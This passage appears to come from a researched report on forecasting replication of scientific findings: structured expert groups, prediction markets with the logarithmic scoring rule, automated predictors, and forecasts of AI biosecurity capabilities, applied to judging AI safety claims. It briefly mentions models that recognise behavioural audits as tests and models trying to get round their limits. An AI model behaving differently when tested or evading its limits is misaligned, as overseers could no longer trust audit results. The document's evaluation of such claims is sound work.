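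The choice of claims may also have helped. Wintle and colleagues used only replications with a high chance of detecting a real effect, which removed many of the doubtful failed replications that Gordon and colleagues warn about. The outcomes were also already public, so the team excluded ten claims that had received media attention and asked anyone who was confident of knowing an answer to stay out of the discussion. Even so, at least one analyst saw signs that the reviewer knew the outcome in 22 of roughly 1,900 comments. The true number could be higher, since reviewers did not have to say what they remembered.

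It is even harder to show that the procedure caused the accuracy, because no comparable group judged the same claims by a simple survey. The closest thing to a control is the first round, and people's estimates improved on average after it. Of the 625 estimates, 254 moved closer to the outcome, 121 moved further away and 250 did not change. The average Brier score fell by 0.03, a modest but useful gain given that individual scores in the first round ranged from about 0.13 to 0.25.

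Some of that gain could have come from thinking about the claim again. Individual gains also may not carry over to the group's average, because averaging already cancels errors that differ from person to person, while discussion can lead everyone to make the same error. There is some support from natural resource management, where *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) applied the procedure and found that pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones and that discussion helped remove ambiguities of wording.

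The 84% is also the combined score of 25 people. Fraser and colleagues say groups usually have four to seven members, and a single group of that size would probably be less accurate, because averaging fewer judgments cancels out less of the individual error.

### What the reviewers wrote

Three analysts sorted the workshop's comments into 24 categories of reasoning. Reviewers wrote about sample size, plausibility, p-values and signs that researchers had tried several analyses and kept the best. They also considered the reputation of authors, journals and whole fields. One reviewer doubted a finding about priming, in which a slight cue supposedly changes how people think or act, because "Priming literature is particularly suspect".

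The more accurate reviewers more often mentioned effect size and reputation, drew on private knowledge (such as familiarity with a research group's methods), and said that a claim lay outside their expertise. These findings are tentative. Four of the 24 categories passed the usual test of statistical significance, but about one would be expected to pass by luck. The analysts also disagreed too often about what counted as private knowledge for that result to be strong evidence.

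A checklist built from these categories would not be much use by itself. Some reviewers trusted a finding because its effect was large, while another thought a "HUGE effect size" was unrealistic. The analysts recorded that these reviewers had all considered effect size, but not whether they had reasoned well. Accurate reviewers may simply have known what size of effect to expect.

Reviewers who gave a wider range of reasons tended to be more accurate, but the range explained only about 17% of the variation in accuracy before discussion. The comments were an incomplete record of people's thinking. The median comment on the main question was 22 words. In the second round, reviewers wrote only 325 of a possible 625 comments on that question, because much of the argument had happened aloud. Some accurate reviewers wrote very little, which may be why weighting by reasons did not work well.

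People who did well on the statistical part of a pre-workshop quiz made smaller errors in the second round. Wintle and colleagues found no such relation for education or number of publications, although with only 25 people they could easily have missed a moderate one.

The comments are most valuable to someone who has to act on the forecast. The same group estimate of 40% could mean that the original sample was too small or that nobody understood the paper. More data would help in the first case, and better-informed reviewers would help in the second.

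Written reasons can also expose a problem that the forecast was not meant to measure. Fraser and colleagues note that a finding can be highly replicable and still be a poor test of the idea behind it. The same applies to a behavioural audit that a model can recognise as a test. The audit could give the same reassuring count every time someone repeats it, so a reviewer should give a high probability of replication. The objection that the model can recognise the test would appear only in the comments.

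### Hours and fatigue

The workshop schedule allowed about 15 minutes to read a claim and make a first estimate, and another 15 to discuss the claim and revise the estimate. At that pace, 25 claims take each person 12.5 hours, spread over two days. A group of five spends 2.5 person-hours on each claim, plus half an hour of a facilitator's time. The whole experiment comes to more than 300 hours of reviewing. Participants received 400 or 1,000 Australian dollars towards travel, depending on where they came from.

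Fraser and colleagues expect people to give less and worse information the longer a session lasts. Most of the project's reviewers were volunteers with little or no pay, which was another reason to keep the task short. Working remotely let people fit reviews around their own schedules, but those in distant time zones could only exchange comments over several days, so they lost much of the discussion that the procedure depends on. The project still went on to collect forecasts for 3,000 claims.

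Half an hour was enough because someone had already picked out a single claim and its key statistics. Anthropic's August risk report rests on eight claims. At the same pace, a group of five could review all eight in 20 person-hours, but they would first need to find the evidence for each claim and work out what would count against it. Some claims, such as the one about threat modelling, have no effect size to look up. A panel with limited time would do better to discuss two or three claims properly than to hurry through all eight.

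## Prediction markets, large panels and software

A repliCATS group spends about half an hour on a claim whether or not anyone in it knows the subject. In a prediction market, people choose which claims to work on and how much to stake on each, so someone who knows a claim well can move its forecast further than others can. The SCORE programme ran a market alongside the structured groups and also tried to replace the judges with software.

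### How a replication market sets a price

Organisers give each participant a stock of tokens and open a market on each finding. A contract pays one token if the finding replicates and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the finding has a 70% chance of replicating should be willing to pay up to 0.7 tokens for a contract, so organisers read the price as the crowd's estimate of that probability. After the replications are finished, organisers exchange participants' tokens for money.

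These markets are small. In the four projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled, a market had about 76 trades on average over a week and a half to two weeks, and a buyer might have waited days for a seller. The organisers therefore used an automated market maker, a program that always stands ready to trade at a price set by a formula. Theirs was the logarithmic market scoring rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) gives the rule in full. If traders hold y contracts that pay on success and n that pay on failure, then

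C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

price of a success contract = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The organisers choose b, and a larger b means it takes more money to move the price.

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 0.50. A trader who puts the chance of replication at 70% buys 84.7 success contracts, which raises the price to 0.70. The cost is

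100 ln(e^0.847 + 1) − 100 ln 2 = 51.1 tokens

or about 0.60 per contract, because the price climbs during the purchase. If the finding replicates, the trader makes 84.7 − 51.1 = 33.6 tokens. If it fails, the trader loses 51.1. On the trader's own estimate, the expected profit is 0.7 × 33.6 − 0.3 × 51.1, or about 8.2 tokens. Stopping at a price of 0.60 would have given an expected 6.1, and pushing on to 0.80 would have given 5.4. The trader does best by moving the price to exactly what they believe, so the rule rewards honesty in the same way as the Brier score.

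Because the market maker trades with everyone, it can lose money overall. The organisers cover any loss, which is at most b ln 2, or 69 tokens in this example.

The price is only roughly a probability. A trader with 20 tokens left could have moved it no further than 0.59, however sure they were, and a cautious trader might stop early to limit their loss. The price therefore depends partly on how many tokens traders have left and how much risk they will take.

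*Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) reports that Replication Markets, the team that ran SCORE's market, adapted the method of the four earlier projects. Because the methods were similar, the team probably used the logarithmic rule too.

### What trading added to a survey

The researchers whose survey averages were correct for 66% of the 103 pooled findings also traded on those findings in prediction markets. Final prices were on the correct side of 50% for 73% of the findings, against a base rate of 49%. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.58, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

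That is a respectable score, but trading may have contributed little to it. The markets predicted seven more findings correctly than the surveys did, five of them in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, and the difference was not statistically significant. The survey averages had almost the same correlation with the outcomes, 0.56. A forecast from the original p-values alone would have been about as accurate as the markets.

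Gordon and colleagues did find a statistically significant difference in average absolute error, which was 0.38 for the markets and 0.42 for the surveys. However, absolute error favors more extreme forecasts, and the market prices were further from 50% than the survey averages. When Gordon and colleagues turned each survey answer into a yes or a no and used the share of yes votes as the forecast, the error fell to 0.39 without any trading. Most of the markets' advantage on this measure therefore seems to come from more extreme forecasts rather than extra knowledge.

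A newer study, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), reports similar results. Each participant got $50 to trade on repeats of classic psychology experiments. The markets and the surveys each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly (64%). Predicting that every finding would replicate would have scored 57%. The markets again had the lower absolute error, but their Brier score of 0.22 was not reliably better than the surveys' 0.24. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43 overall, but 0.08 in the first batch of 12 findings and 0.56 in the second batch of 16, so the results of any one small market are weak evidence.

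Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt that the small gain justifies the cost of running a market. They also point out that participants always filled in the survey before they traded. People who know they will soon bet money on their answers may think harder about them, so a survey without a market might do worse.

Like the surveys, the markets overestimated how many findings would replicate. The average price was 63% in the pooled data, where 49% of findings replicated, and 70% in the newer study, where 57% did. Low prices were more reliable than high ones. Of the 31 pooled findings that ended below 50%, 28 failed to replicate, whereas about a third of those that ended above 50% failed. About 65% of the eventual reduction in error came in the first hour and 90% within a week, and the later trades were mostly noise.

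Organisers could run a market on a claim in a system card, such as whether an outside team will confirm that Opus 5.5 tries to get round its limits 85% less often than earlier models. But a market can pool only what its traders know. Chandrashekar and colleagues barred the people running the replications from trading. Insiders would be a bigger problem in a market on a developer's claim, because the company's staff would have most of the useful information. If the organisers barred them, the price would reflect little more than the published documents.

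A developer could also try to raise the price by trading in the market itself. In the example above, pushing the price from 0.50 to 0.90 would risk 161 tokens. At a dollar a token, that is trivial compared with what a headline about 90% confidence in its safety claim would be worth. If the claim was false, other traders could profit by pushing the price back down, but they would do so only if they had some reason to think it was false.

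### Three thousand forecasts and 37 outcomes

Replication Markets forecast 3,000 claims, one from each of 3,000 papers, in ten monthly rounds of 300 between August 2019 and September 2020. In each round, forecasters first answered a paid survey without seeing one another's answers, and then traded for two weeks. Most were academics in early or mid-career, according to Social Science Space's *Using prediction markets to forecast replication across fields* (2020). The team expected 500 forecasters and promised the most accurate more than $100,000 in total, according to its invitation, *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019). The earlier projects had asked traders to consider a few dozen findings at most, so each claim probably got much less attention here.

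The repliCATS project assessed the same papers with its structured groups. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, scored both teams against 37 independent replications with large enough samples to give a fairly clear answer:

| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, median | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AUC, range | 0.72–0.82 | 0.68–0.81 |
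| Classification accuracy, median | 73% | 68% |
| Classification accuracy, range | 68–76% | 59–78% |

Each team combined individual answers into one forecast in several ways, and the medians and ranges appear to cover all of them. The two teams tied on AUC. The markets' 73% classification accuracy corresponds to 27 of the 37 papers and repliCATS's 68% to 25, a difference of two papers. The usual 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 57% to 85% for the markets and 51% to 80% for repliCATS.

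The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because they come without the base rate, the share of the 37 papers that replicated. The best available guide is the larger set of SCORE replications. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of 164 papers in that set replicated. If the 37 were typical, a judge who gave the same answer every time would have scored a little over 50%, and both teams did well above that. But in a random sample of 37, the share that replicated could easily have been anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. At either extreme, giving the same answer every time would have scored about as well as repliCATS. The AUC is a safer measure here because it does not reward a judge for guessing the base rate.

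The 37 papers may not represent the other 2,963 either. Tyner and colleagues chose papers at random, but teams could repeat only the studies they had the resources and expertise for. Forecasters might do better or worse on studies that are hard to repeat.

The replication rate depends on the criterion used. Besides the usual test of statistical significance, Tyner and colleagues applied twelve other criteria, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest figure came from pooling the new data with the original data, so the original results helped determine whether they had replicated. A market's contract needs to specify one of these criteria before trading starts. Under the strictest criterion, a judge who always answered no would have been right 71% of the time, about as often as the human forecasters were under the usual one.

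### Why other figures are in circulation

In its press release on SCORE, the Center for Open Science gives success rates of 76% and 78% for the human forecasts, "by best performing metric". These figures are the tops of the two accuracy ranges, which the teams would have scored if they had known beforehand which way of combining answers would work best on these 37 papers. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset contains forecasts from 38 ways of combining answers, one more than the number of outcomes available for choosing between them. With so many methods, the best score is probably partly due to luck, so the medians are a fairer estimate of future accuracy.

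The press release also seems to swap the two teams' figures. It lists repliCATS first and so gives it 76%, but in Mody and colleagues' results the top of the range is 78% for repliCATS and 76% for the markets. Jones (2026) repeats the figures in *Nature*, with the caveat that people scored this well "at their best". Zimmer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* that experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications, but Mody and colleagues used 37.

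Even the best figures are below the 80% to 90% that Twardy (2021), who led Replication Markets, thought should be possible. One of his reasons was that earlier traders never learned how their forecasts had turned out and so could not improve. SCORE did not fix this, because the pandemic delayed the replications until after trading had ended. He also noted that simple models using p-values or the text of a paper did nearly as well as markets but made different predictions, which suggests that combining them with human forecasts could help.

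The repliCATS result is further from expectations, since the project's earlier 25-claim test had given a classification accuracy of 84% and an AUC of 0.94. Some of the drop could be chance, because 21 correct out of 25 in that test and 25 out of 37 in SCORE are not reliably different. There are also good reasons to expect a lower score in SCORE. The 84% was the pooled score of 25 people, mostly from psychology, on outcomes that were already public. SCORE used smaller groups and papers from fields as far apart as finance and criminology, and the outcomes had not been published, so participants could not have remembered them.

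Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributed. For a small group reviewing an unfamiliar claim, though, 68% is a more realistic expectation than 84%.

### Software trained to imitate experts

Three SCORE teams tried to automate the forecasts. A team led by Pennsylvania State University built Synthetic Markets, in which bots trade in place of people. TwoSix Technologies built A+, which analyses the structure of a paper's text, and a team at the University of Southern California built MACROSCORE.

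Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems failed to distinguish findings that replicated from those that did not. The teams had designed them to predict experts' judgments of a claim because they had thousands of those judgments and few replication outcomes. The systems matched the overall spread of human judgments moderately well, but software can do that and still give high and low scores to the wrong papers. The human forecasts had an AUC of 0.76, so a faithful copy of them would have been useful. The systems seem to have captured experts' general level of optimism but not what makes them doubt a particular paper.

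Earlier work had been more encouraging. *The Language of Non Replicable Research*, for example, used 299 studies that other researchers had tried to replicate. A model given a paper's wording predicted the replication outcomes better than one given only background data, such as details about the authors. The Center for Open Science sees the SCORE results as a reason to be cautious about such findings.

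### A competition for newer systems

In 2025, the Center for Open Science opened a public competition to see whether anyone could do better. Teams could use any automated method, including language models. For each claim, they received the key sentence from the paper, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They returned a probability of replication, which the organisers graded with the Brier score. The first two rounds used SCORE claims whose outcomes were still unpublished. This matters especially for language models, which can answer correctly from memory if their training data included the result of a replication.

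In the first round, no team did better than someone who answers 50% to every claim, as the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports. The organisers then released the outcomes of that round for teams to learn from, and the results improved sharply. The last column in this table compares the fifth of claims that the systems rated highest with the fifth they rated lowest:

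| Round | Claims scored | Base rate | Teams that beat a constant 50% | Gap in replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

These figures use each team's best entry, so they somewhat overstate how well the teams did. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the organisers' paper on the first two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The median system in the second round therefore still did worse than SCORE's human forecasters, although on different claims. According to the organisers, the best systems did as well as or better than earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the attempt.

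The third round was a harder test because its claims came from a separate project on health behaviour. The systems could still rank claims, with 61% of the top-rated fifth replicating compared with 29% of the bottom fifth. But their probabilities were poorly calibrated, and findings they rated as very likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that teams had got used to the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds, and warns that 41 claims are too few for firm conclusions. Systems that learn to recognise sound findings in one collection can apparently be overconfident about the next.

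The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* sets a target of Brier scores consistently below 0.20 for automated forecasts to be of practical use. A calibrated judge who could only sort claims into two equal piles, one with a 72% chance of replicating and one with a 28% chance, would score about 0.20. That judge would classify 72% of claims correctly, close to the accuracy of SCORE's markets. The human traders in Chandrashekar's study scored 0.22, which would have missed the target.

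The published results do not separate language models from other methods, so they cannot show how well a language model judges replicability. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) is a standard test for language-model agents on replicability in the same fields.

Checking whether results can be reproduced is closer than forecasting to what an assessor does with a developer's logs. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) describes an experiment on this task that randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some left most of the work to it. The AI-assisted teams did better than the AI-led teams, but no better than the teams without AI. Later models may change that result.

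## Beginners and experienced assessors on unreviewed research

Most of the findings in the studies discussed so far had passed peer review, and forecasters often judged them years after publication. Someone who must act on a claim in the week it appears can't rely on peer review or later research. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a test of judges in that position, conducted as part of SCORE, using preprints from the first months of the pandemic. Undergraduates and more experienced judges assessed the same claims with the repliCATS procedure, while a separate team ran surveys and a prediction market.

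### The claims and the judges

In April and May 2020, the researchers searched three servers for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and took one claim from each of 100 preprints. Every claim was a statistically significant result about human behaviour. Topics included Italians' reactions to COVID-19 jokes during lockdown and the link between political views and social distancing in the United States.

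Replication teams picked claims that suited their expertise and completed 35 replications. The researchers set aside six that had too little statistical power. Each of the other 29 had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. Teams collected new data for 16 of these, and 11 succeeded. The other 13 used secondary data, meaning existing datasets that the original authors had not used, and 8 succeeded. In total, 19 of the 29 replications succeeded, a base rate of 65.5%.

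Some of the ten failures were clear. In one, a correlation of 0.81 in a Spanish study of 64 people fell to −0.01 in data on 700 people. Two others were close, with p-values of 0.07 and 0.09 against a threshold of 0.05, and counting them as successes would have raised the base rate to 72%.

The 88 beginners were undergraduates at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill who earned extra credit in courses taught by the lead author, Alexandru Marcoci. They had taken an average of 1.7 courses in statistics or research methods, and hardly any had published a paper. The 98 experienced participants had all worked with repliCATS before and received $200 for judging ten claims. Most were graduate students or early-career researchers. They averaged 4.4 courses and eight publications, and about a third had experience with replication studies. They scored 11.9 out of 22 on a quiz about statistics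 and research practices, while the beginners scored 6.6.

The experienced assessors had experience in judging research. Neither they nor the beginners had expertise in the subject of each claim, and the researchers doubt that anyone could be an expert in such a mixture of topics.

Participants worked in groups of four to six. They each made a private estimate, discussed the claim by typed messages, and then made a second private estimate. They had the same materials as in the Rotterdam workshop, including a link to the full paper. Two groups of beginners and two experienced groups judged each claim. The experienced participants took part in August and September 2020, and the beginners in autumn 2020 and spring 2021. The beginners who took part in spring had seen much more of the pandemic, which may have given them an advantage.

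### Individuals, groups and a constant yes

The researchers scored classification accuracy for individuals and for groups. Individual accuracy is how often single participants were right, on average. For group accuracy, the researchers combined each group's estimates into one forecast and counted how many forecasts were right. Two groups of beginners and two groups of experienced participants assessed each of the 29 claims, which gave 58 group forecasts from beginners and 58 from experienced participants.

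| Classification accuracy (95% interval) | Beginners | Experienced | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, before discussion | 67.5% (61.8–73.2) | 64.2% (59.4–68.9) | 65.5% |
| Individuals, after discussion | 69.4% (61.4–77.5) | 61.3% (53.8–68.8) | 65.5% |
| Groups, before discussion | 59% (46–70) | 69% (56–79) | 65.5% |
| Groups, after discussion | 66% (53–76) | 64% (51–75) | 65.5% |

The intervals for individuals come from the researchers' statistical models. The researchers gave no intervals for the groups' classification accuracy, so the table shows the usual intervals for 58 independent forecasts. These are probably too narrow, because the 58 forecasts concern only 29 outcomes.

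Comparing individuals and comparing groups can give opposite results. Before discussion, the average beginner did slightly better than the average experienced participant, but the beginners' groups did 10 points worse than the experienced groups. After discussion, the average beginner's lead had grown to 8 points, while the groups were nearly level.

The researchers conclude that both kinds of participant have "some ability to make better-than-chance predictions". They take chance to be 50%, but answering yes every time would have scored 65.5%, and every interval in the table includes that figure. After discussion, the beginners' groups were right in 38 of 58 cases, the same number as answering yes every time, and the experienced groups were right in 37.

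An estimate of exactly 50% counted as a prediction of success, so a participant who had no idea and answered 50% every time would have scored 65.5%, the same as one who always predicted success.

Measuring accuracy by absolute error leads to the same conclusion. After discussion, individual beginners scored 0.577 and experienced individuals 0.569, both reliably above the 0.5 that someone would score by answering 50% every time. But a judge who gave every claim the base rate of 65.5% would have scored 0.548, which is within both groups' intervals, and giving every claim 100% would have scored 0.655, which is above both intervals.

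Nobody knew the baseline beforehand, so comparing people with it may seem unfair. Participants predicted the overall rate well. On the claims with outcomes, their average forecast was about 65% for experienced participants and 67% for beginners before discussion. But forecasters in Gordon and colleagues' pooled data were about as optimistic, and only half of those findings replicated. Forecasters seem to expect 60% to 70% of findings to hold up whatever set they are given, which happened to be right for this set.

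The forecasts correlated only weakly with whether the claims replicated, at 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. With only 29 claims, a moderate ability to predict replication could easily go undetected, so these results do not rule it out.

### What the second round changed

Across all 100 claims, beginners changed their best estimates by about 5 percentage points more than experienced participants did. Beginners also became more confident, narrowing the average interval between their lower and upper bounds from 30.9 to 28.9 points. The experienced participants' average interval barely changed, from 31.7 to 31.8.

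The group percentages correspond to these numbers of correct forecasts:

| Type of replication | Beginners, before → after | Experienced, before → after | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data (32 forecasts) | 20 → 20 | 23 → 23 | 22 |
| Secondary data (26 forecasts) | 14 → 18 | 17 → 14 | 16 |
| All (58 forecasts) | 34 → 38 | 40 → 37 | 38 |

Discussion made no net difference to either group on new-data replications. The beginners' rise from 59% to 66% and the experienced groups' fall from 69% to 64% came entirely from the secondary-data replications, where the beginners gained four correct forecasts and the experienced groups lost three. These numbers are small, and the secondary-data replications fit the question least well, because the researchers had asked participants to imagine direct repetitions of the original study and a secondary dataset may measure something slightly different.

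The researchers suggest that beginners gain more from discussion because each knows too little to judge a claim alone, while experienced participants may be set in their ways. They call this explanation speculative, and the evidence for it is thin. Individual beginners' classification accuracy improved by about 6 points relative to the experienced participants', but their absolute-error accuracy rose only from 0.563 to 0.577. Their average forecast for the 29 claims also rose by 2.3 points. Most of these claims replicated, so raising every forecast by that amount would have produced half the gain in absolute-error accuracy without any better understanding of the claims.

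It is harder to explain why the experienced participants did not improve. In the Rotterdam workshop, people with a similar background improved on average in the second round. They had talked face to face, which may matter, but they had also judged published psychology findings, whose outcomes were better known.

One further result is best left aside. The researchers report that 70% of beginners and 46% of experienced participants moved at least one estimate out of the 40% to 60% range, and that only about 2% of first-round estimates lay outside it. The 2% figure cannot be right for the beginners, whose average first estimate was 63%. Even if 2% of their estimates had been 100% and the rest 60%, the average would have been below 61%.

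### The p-value, the surveys and the market

The separate forecasting team recruited mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, many of whom had forecast for SCORE before. On average, 37 people answered the survey on each claim and 16 traded on it. Unlike in earlier markets, the opening price depended on the original p-value. It was 0.8 for p-values of 0.001 or less, 0.4 for those between 0.001 and 0.01, and 0.3 for higher ones. The opening price was therefore a simple rule that predicted success only for the strongest results and could be applied without reading the paper.

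In the supplement to *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the researchers repeat the analysis with a stricter requirement for statistical power, which leaves 24 claims, and with all 35 replications. Putting the three versions together shows how much depends on which replications count:

| Classification accuracy | 29 claims | Strictest 24 | All 35 |
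|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 66% | 67% | 57% |
| Opening price, from the p-value | 76% | 83% | 71% |
| Final market price | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| Survey average | 72% | 75% | 63% |
| Five top-ranked survey forecasters | 76% | 79% | 66% |
| Beginners' groups, after discussion | 66% | 67% | 63% |
| Experienced groups, after discussion | 64% | 69% | 57% |

The p-value rule did best or tied for best in every version. On the main set of 29 claims, the market opened on the correct side of 50% for 22 and closed on the correct side for 20, so trading made the forecasts slightly worse. The three versions share most of their claims, so their results are not independent. The margins are also small, since 22 correct answers is only three more than answering yes to every claim would have given.

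Still, the opening price, the final price and the survey average each correlated with the outcomes at between 0.41 and 0.49, and all three correlations were statistically significant. So the preprints contained usable information about which claims would hold up. Some of that information was in the p-value, which participants in the structured groups could normally see too but seem to have given too little weight. The surveys may also have done better because they averaged more people, with 37 judging each claim compared with about ten of each kind in the structured groups.

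The team chose the five top-ranked forecasters without knowing any outcomes, using surrogate scoring, which estimates each person's accuracy by comparing their forecasts with those of their peers. The method could help with safety claims, which often never get a clear outcome. Here it raised the number of correct forecasts from 21 to 22 of 29, too small a gain to show that it works. It would also presumably fail when most peers make the same mistake.

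Agreement among judges was a poor guide to their accuracy. Over all 100 claims, the experienced participants' forecasts had a correlation of 0.68 with the final market prices, compared with only 0.35 for the beginners' forecasts. Experienced people in two separate exercises evidently noticed similar things about a paper. Yet on the 29 claims that had an outcome, the experienced participants' forecasts had a correlation of only 0.25 with the outcomes. If several qualified assessors agree about a safety claim, part of the reason may be that they had the same training and share its blind spots.

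### Whether expertise is needed

In an early version of a paper later published in a journal, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims*, Marcoci, Parsons and colleagues (2023) wrote that "expertise may not be required for credibility assessment of some research findings". They reported that novices classified 61% of 35 claims correctly and experts 55%. The replication rate in that version was 60%, so predicting that every claim would replicate would have been more accurate than the experts and one percentage point less accurate than the novices. The abstract of the journal version does not include the sentence about expertise. In it, the researchers call for more work on who the right experts are. They also replaced "experts" and "novices" with "experienced participants" and "beginners".

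The change was sensible. A study can show that a task does not need expertise only if people without expertise do it well. In this study, neither group did reliably better than someone who had not read the claims, so the lack of a clear difference between the groups could simply mean that both found the task too hard.

It is also not certain that the groups were equally good. In the abstract, the researchers give the individual scores of 61% and 69% and write that the difference in accuracy was not significant. That is true of absolute-error accuracy. In classification accuracy, the beginners' 8-point lead was statistically significant (interval 0.7 to 15.6), though not under the stricter power requirement. The researchers also estimate that the true difference in absolute-error accuracy is within 0.05 either way. The results for individuals support this, but the interval for groups includes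 an advantage of up to 0.087 for the experienced groups.

The search for traits of accurate judges was weak because each person's score rested on only about three claims. Most participants judged about ten of the 100 claims, and only 29 of the 100 had a usable outcome. Someone with real skill could easily get two of three wrong. Quiz scores, experience with preregistration and experience of research on research all had correlations close to zero with individual classification accuracy. The only significant result was that people who knew more about questionable research practices did slightly worse after discussion, which could well be luck, since six traits were tested in two rounds.

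The researchers offer several reasons why experience did not help. One is that their experienced participants lacked knowledge of the subjects. This is plausible, but the cancer researchers whom Benjamin and colleagues tested knew their subject well and still did badly. Another is that some replications used secondary data. The researchers point out that the experienced groups correctly forecast about 72% of new-data replications and the beginners' groups about 63%. The difference is three forecasts out of 32, and the experienced groups got only one more right than they would have by answering yes every time. The researchers also write that both groups did better on new data than on secondary data. This was true before discussion, but afterwards the beginners did better on secondary data.

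A third explanation is that preprints about a fast-moving crisis are unusually hard to judge, and that rules of thumb learned from journal articles work less well on them. The p-value rule counts against the first part, since this simple statistical cue worked about as well here as it had on published findings. The second part could still be true, because experienced readers may have reacted to rough writing or a missing detail that had little to do with whether the result would replicate. The study did not include published papers for comparison, so it can't settle the matter.

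As in the earlier studies, someone had already picked out each claim and its key statistics, so the beginners' result is weak evidence of how well members of the public would do with the preprints alone.

### From preprints to system cards

A system card is much like these preprints. It is new, it has not gone through a journal's peer review, and customers and officials may act on it before outsiders have had time to repeat the tests. It also covers more subjects than any one reader knows well, so even its skilled readers are mostly like the experienced participants, who had general skill in reading evidence but little knowledge of the particular topic.

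The preprints, however, had methods and results that anyone could read. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, lists what developers typically leave out. When developers claim that a model refuses most harmful requests, they often omit the requests and the instructions given to the people rating the answers. When they claim that outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons, they almost never publish the test procedure or their reasons for choosing the threshold. They also tend to give only a vague account of how they rate overall risk.

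These are the position paper's general judgements, not counts from a sample of system cards, and some developers publish more than others. Where these judgements apply, readers cannot look up how a test was run or how strong the result was, as participants in the preprint study could.

Each of the 100 preprints reported an effect, whereas many important safety claims are that testers looked for a dangerous capability and did not find it. Judging such a claim means asking whether the search was thorough enough to find the capability if it existed, and the preprint study did not test anyone's ability to do that.

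## How well experts have predicted results about AI systems

Few safety claims have a known outcome to check people's judgments against, so the closest studies gave people the easier task of predicting how AI systems would do on a test or in an experiment. The studies later compared these predictions with the results.

These forecasts show how well people understand what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. An assessor reading a risk report has to judge whether its tests justify its conclusion, which is a different task. Someone could be good at one and poor at the other.

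### A virology test and a laboratory trial

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked them when language models would be able to do various things, such as outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

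The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in virology experiments and was developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own areas, and that OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on the test.

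Most participants expected models to reach the level of the best team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, one of the test's creators, found that o3 had already matched that level by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was more than five years too late. The institute reports the same error for both groups, so a good record in geopolitics did not obviously help forecasters avoid it.

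The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top team. A model did so earlier than the experts expected, so by their reasoning, their estimate of the risk should have been five times higher almost as soon as they gave it.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake when predicting how much AI would help people in a laboratory, rather than how well it would do on a written test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about a randomized trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their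 biosecurity safeguards removed.

The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks:

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

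Superforecasters came closest on both success rates and virologists were furthest away, with biosecurity experts in between. But most of the virologists' error was about novices in general, because they greatly overestimated how many would succeed without AI. The gap between their median forecasts with and without AI, a rough guide to how much they expected AI to help, was almost the same as the superforecasters'. In relative terms, the virologists expected less from AI. Their median forecast was a third higher with AI than without it, while the superforecasters' was twice as high.

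The superforecasters' advantage is also uncertain. None of the tests comparing one group with the others showed a statistically significant difference. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups kept the same order in a little over 75% of cases. They consider this robust, but there is still a fair chance that another sample of forecasters would produce a different order.

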